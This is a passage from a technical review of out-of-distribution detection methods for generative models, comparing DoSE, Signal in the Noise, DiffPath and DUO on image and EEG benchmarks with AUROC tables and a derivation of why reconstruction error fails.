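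The likelihood fails as it does on images. Removing fast activity from a recording makes it smoother and raises its likelihood, and completely flat segments have the highest likelihoods.

On TUAB, DoSE is barely better than the typicality test. On CAUEEG, its average is 0.094 higher than the typicality test's, and it beats Signal in the Noise on six of the 15 alterations. This may be because CAUEEG is less varied, so its familiar segments have a narrower range of values for each statistic. Consistent with this, the detectors trained on CAUEEG scored TUAB recordings as somewhat out-of-distribution, while those trained on TUAB hardly distinguished the two datasets.

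Bomatter and Gouk helped develop Signal in the Noise. The alterations are artificial, and several change the frequencies in the signal, while one of the detector's two tests measures frequencies in the code. An independent evaluation on recordings from other hospitals would be stronger evidence.

### Classifiers and diagnostic accuracy

Bomatter and Gouk also tested four detectors that use the outputs or internal activations of a diagnostic classifier. Most of their AUROCs on TUAB were near 0.5. On CAUEEG recordings with the top of the head as reference, all four scored between 0.230 and 0.366, so the classifier tended to be more confident about the altered recordings than the originals. One of the four, the energy score, did better than Signal in the Noise in a difficult case, detecting the mildest high-pass filter on CAUEEG with an AUROC of 0.640 against 0.606.

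A classifier's confidence is still useful for finding its mistakes on familiar recordings. The table shows how rejecting inputs changed the accuracy of the normal-or-abnormal diagnosis on TUAB. The mixed data contain every test segment plus a copy resampled to 200 Hz. The confidence rule rejects a segment if the estimated probability of a correct diagnosis is below 60%.

| Rejection rule | Accuracy, familiar | Share kept, familiar | Accuracy, mixed | Share kept, mixed |
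|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Signal in the Noise | 80.8% | 98.5% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| Classifier confidence | 83.8% | 88.1% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| Both | 84.1% | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

The figures imply that the classifier was right on only about 54.5% of the resampled copies, where guessing would give 50%. Signal in the Noise rejected about 99.5% of these copies and 1.5% of the familiar segments. The accuracy experiment did not include DoSE, but DoSE's AUROC on this alteration was 0.826. If its scores followed Gaussian distributions with equal spreads, DoSE would catch only about 16% of the copies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

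### Is the log-determinant worth computing?

Signal in the Noise usually beats DoSE without computing a log-determinant. This does not show that the log-determinant is useless, because the detectors differ in two other ways. Signal in the Noise tests the code's shape as well as its length, and it combines its statistics by a different rule.

Bomatter and colleagues isolated the effect of their rule by replacing it with kernel density estimates, as in DoSE. With the two tests of the code, this gave an AUROC of 0.913 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, compared with 0.948 for the original rule and 0.802 for DoSE (all fitted on training data). Most of the improvement over DoSE therefore comes from the statistics. But no experiment added the log-determinant to the tests of the code or removed it from DoSE, so its contribution is unknown. Their rule can't include the log-determinant directly, because taking the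 highest rank requires knowing whether high or low values are suspicious, and an OOD input's log-determinant can be unusually high or low.

The CAUEEG results are indirect evidence in its favour. With half of the channels shuffled, the AUROC rose from 0.766 for the typicality test to 0.968 for DoSE, so at least one of the two parts contained information that the total lacked. That part could have been the latent log-density. Separate AUROCs for each statistic would settle this with little extra work, since the researchers had already computed all three statistics, but neither paper reports them.

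### Statistics from the diffusion path

Diffusion models also offer statistics that Glow cannot, because their networks can be run at many noise levels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduces DiffPath, a detector that follows an image along the probability-flow path towards noise and records the noise that the network predicts at each step. DiffPath sums the first, second and third powers of these predictions, and does the same for their rate of change, which gives six statistics. Like DoSE, it then fits a density estimate, here a mixture of Gaussians, to determine which values are usual. The odd powers preserve signs. A simpler version, with one statistic and no odd powers, could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives (AUROC 0.500), while the full version scored 0.994.

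Using more statistics did not always help. With a model trained on ImageNet, the single statistic scored 0.965 on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, while all six together scored 0.856.

DiffPath uses one diffusion model for every task and refits only the density estimate. With a model trained on CelebA, it averaged 0.931 over twelve pairs. DoSE averaged 0.928 but had results for only nine of those pairs, on which DiffPath averaged 0.918. The DoSE figures are the original ones for Glow, and later reruns have not matched them.

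DiffPath, by Heng and colleagues, and Signal in the Noise make nearly opposite assumptions. DiffPath relies on the diffusion model turning even unfamiliar images into approximately Gaussian noise, whereas Signal in the Noise looks for codes that are not Gaussian. These assumptions are compatible, because a code can look like noise to the eye and still fail a test on thousands of coordinates. However, path statistics may be less useful for flow matching. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) argues that ordinary flow-matching models send unfamiliar inputs along straight paths that look just like those of valid data.

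Other detectors use the same approach. *SCOPED* (2025) fits a kernel density estimate to a single statistic based on the curvature of the model's log-density, and *DOSE3* (2025) applies sums of powers like DiffPath's to vehicle movements.

### Reconstruction and sensitivity

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, combine a diffusion model's reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive its internal features are. They first show why reconstruction error alone can fail. Let D_p be the ideal denoiser for familiar images and D_q the ideal one for OOD images, and let e_p and e_q be the average squared errors each makes on its own kind. If D_p processes both kinds, its average error on OOD images exceeds its error on familiar ones by

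$$(e_q-e_p)+\mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_p-D_q\rVert^2.$$

The squared term is never negative, but e_q can be much smaller than e_p because simple images are easy to denoise. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the squared term offset only 18% to 51% of this gap on SVHN, so SVHN images had the lower reconstruction error.

Sensitivity can still reveal such inputs. Suppose familiar data take only the values −1 and 1, and an OOD input is 0. Strong noise leaves little information about which familiar value an input came from, so the denoiser predicts something near 0 and reconstructs the OOD input almost perfectly. But the prediction is most sensitive to small changes in the noisy input when that input is near 0. DUO measures sensitivity by slightly perturbing the noisy image in 32 random directions and recording how much the features in one intermediate layer change. It then standardises the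 reconstruction error and the sensitivity using their values on familiar images, and takes a weighted sum. Unlike DoSE, it treats only high values as suspicious and fits no density.

The table compares published AUROCs with two sets of DoSE figures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CelebA → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath, CelebA model | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 0.998 |
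| DUO | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 1.000 |
| DoSE-SVM, original Glow | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.571 | 0.949 |
| DoSE, DUO paper's Glow | 0.752 | 0.456 | 0.504 | 0.630 |

DUO scored 0.876 on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, far above the likelihood, the typicality test and DoSE, which have all scored below 0.6 on that pair. On CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, DUO scored only 0.657.

Over all 12 pairs in the benchmark, DUO averaged 0.897 and DoSE 0.693, but the two methods use different models as well as different statistics. The Glow models also behaved differently from the original ones. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the typicality test scored 0.714 instead of 0.870, and WAIC scored 0.760 instead of 0.143. The typicality test averaged 0.701, slightly above DoSE, so splitting the likelihood did not help overall on these models. Neither Javid and colleagues nor Heng's group ran DoSE on a diffusion model, although the probability-flow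 equation would provide the statistics it needs.
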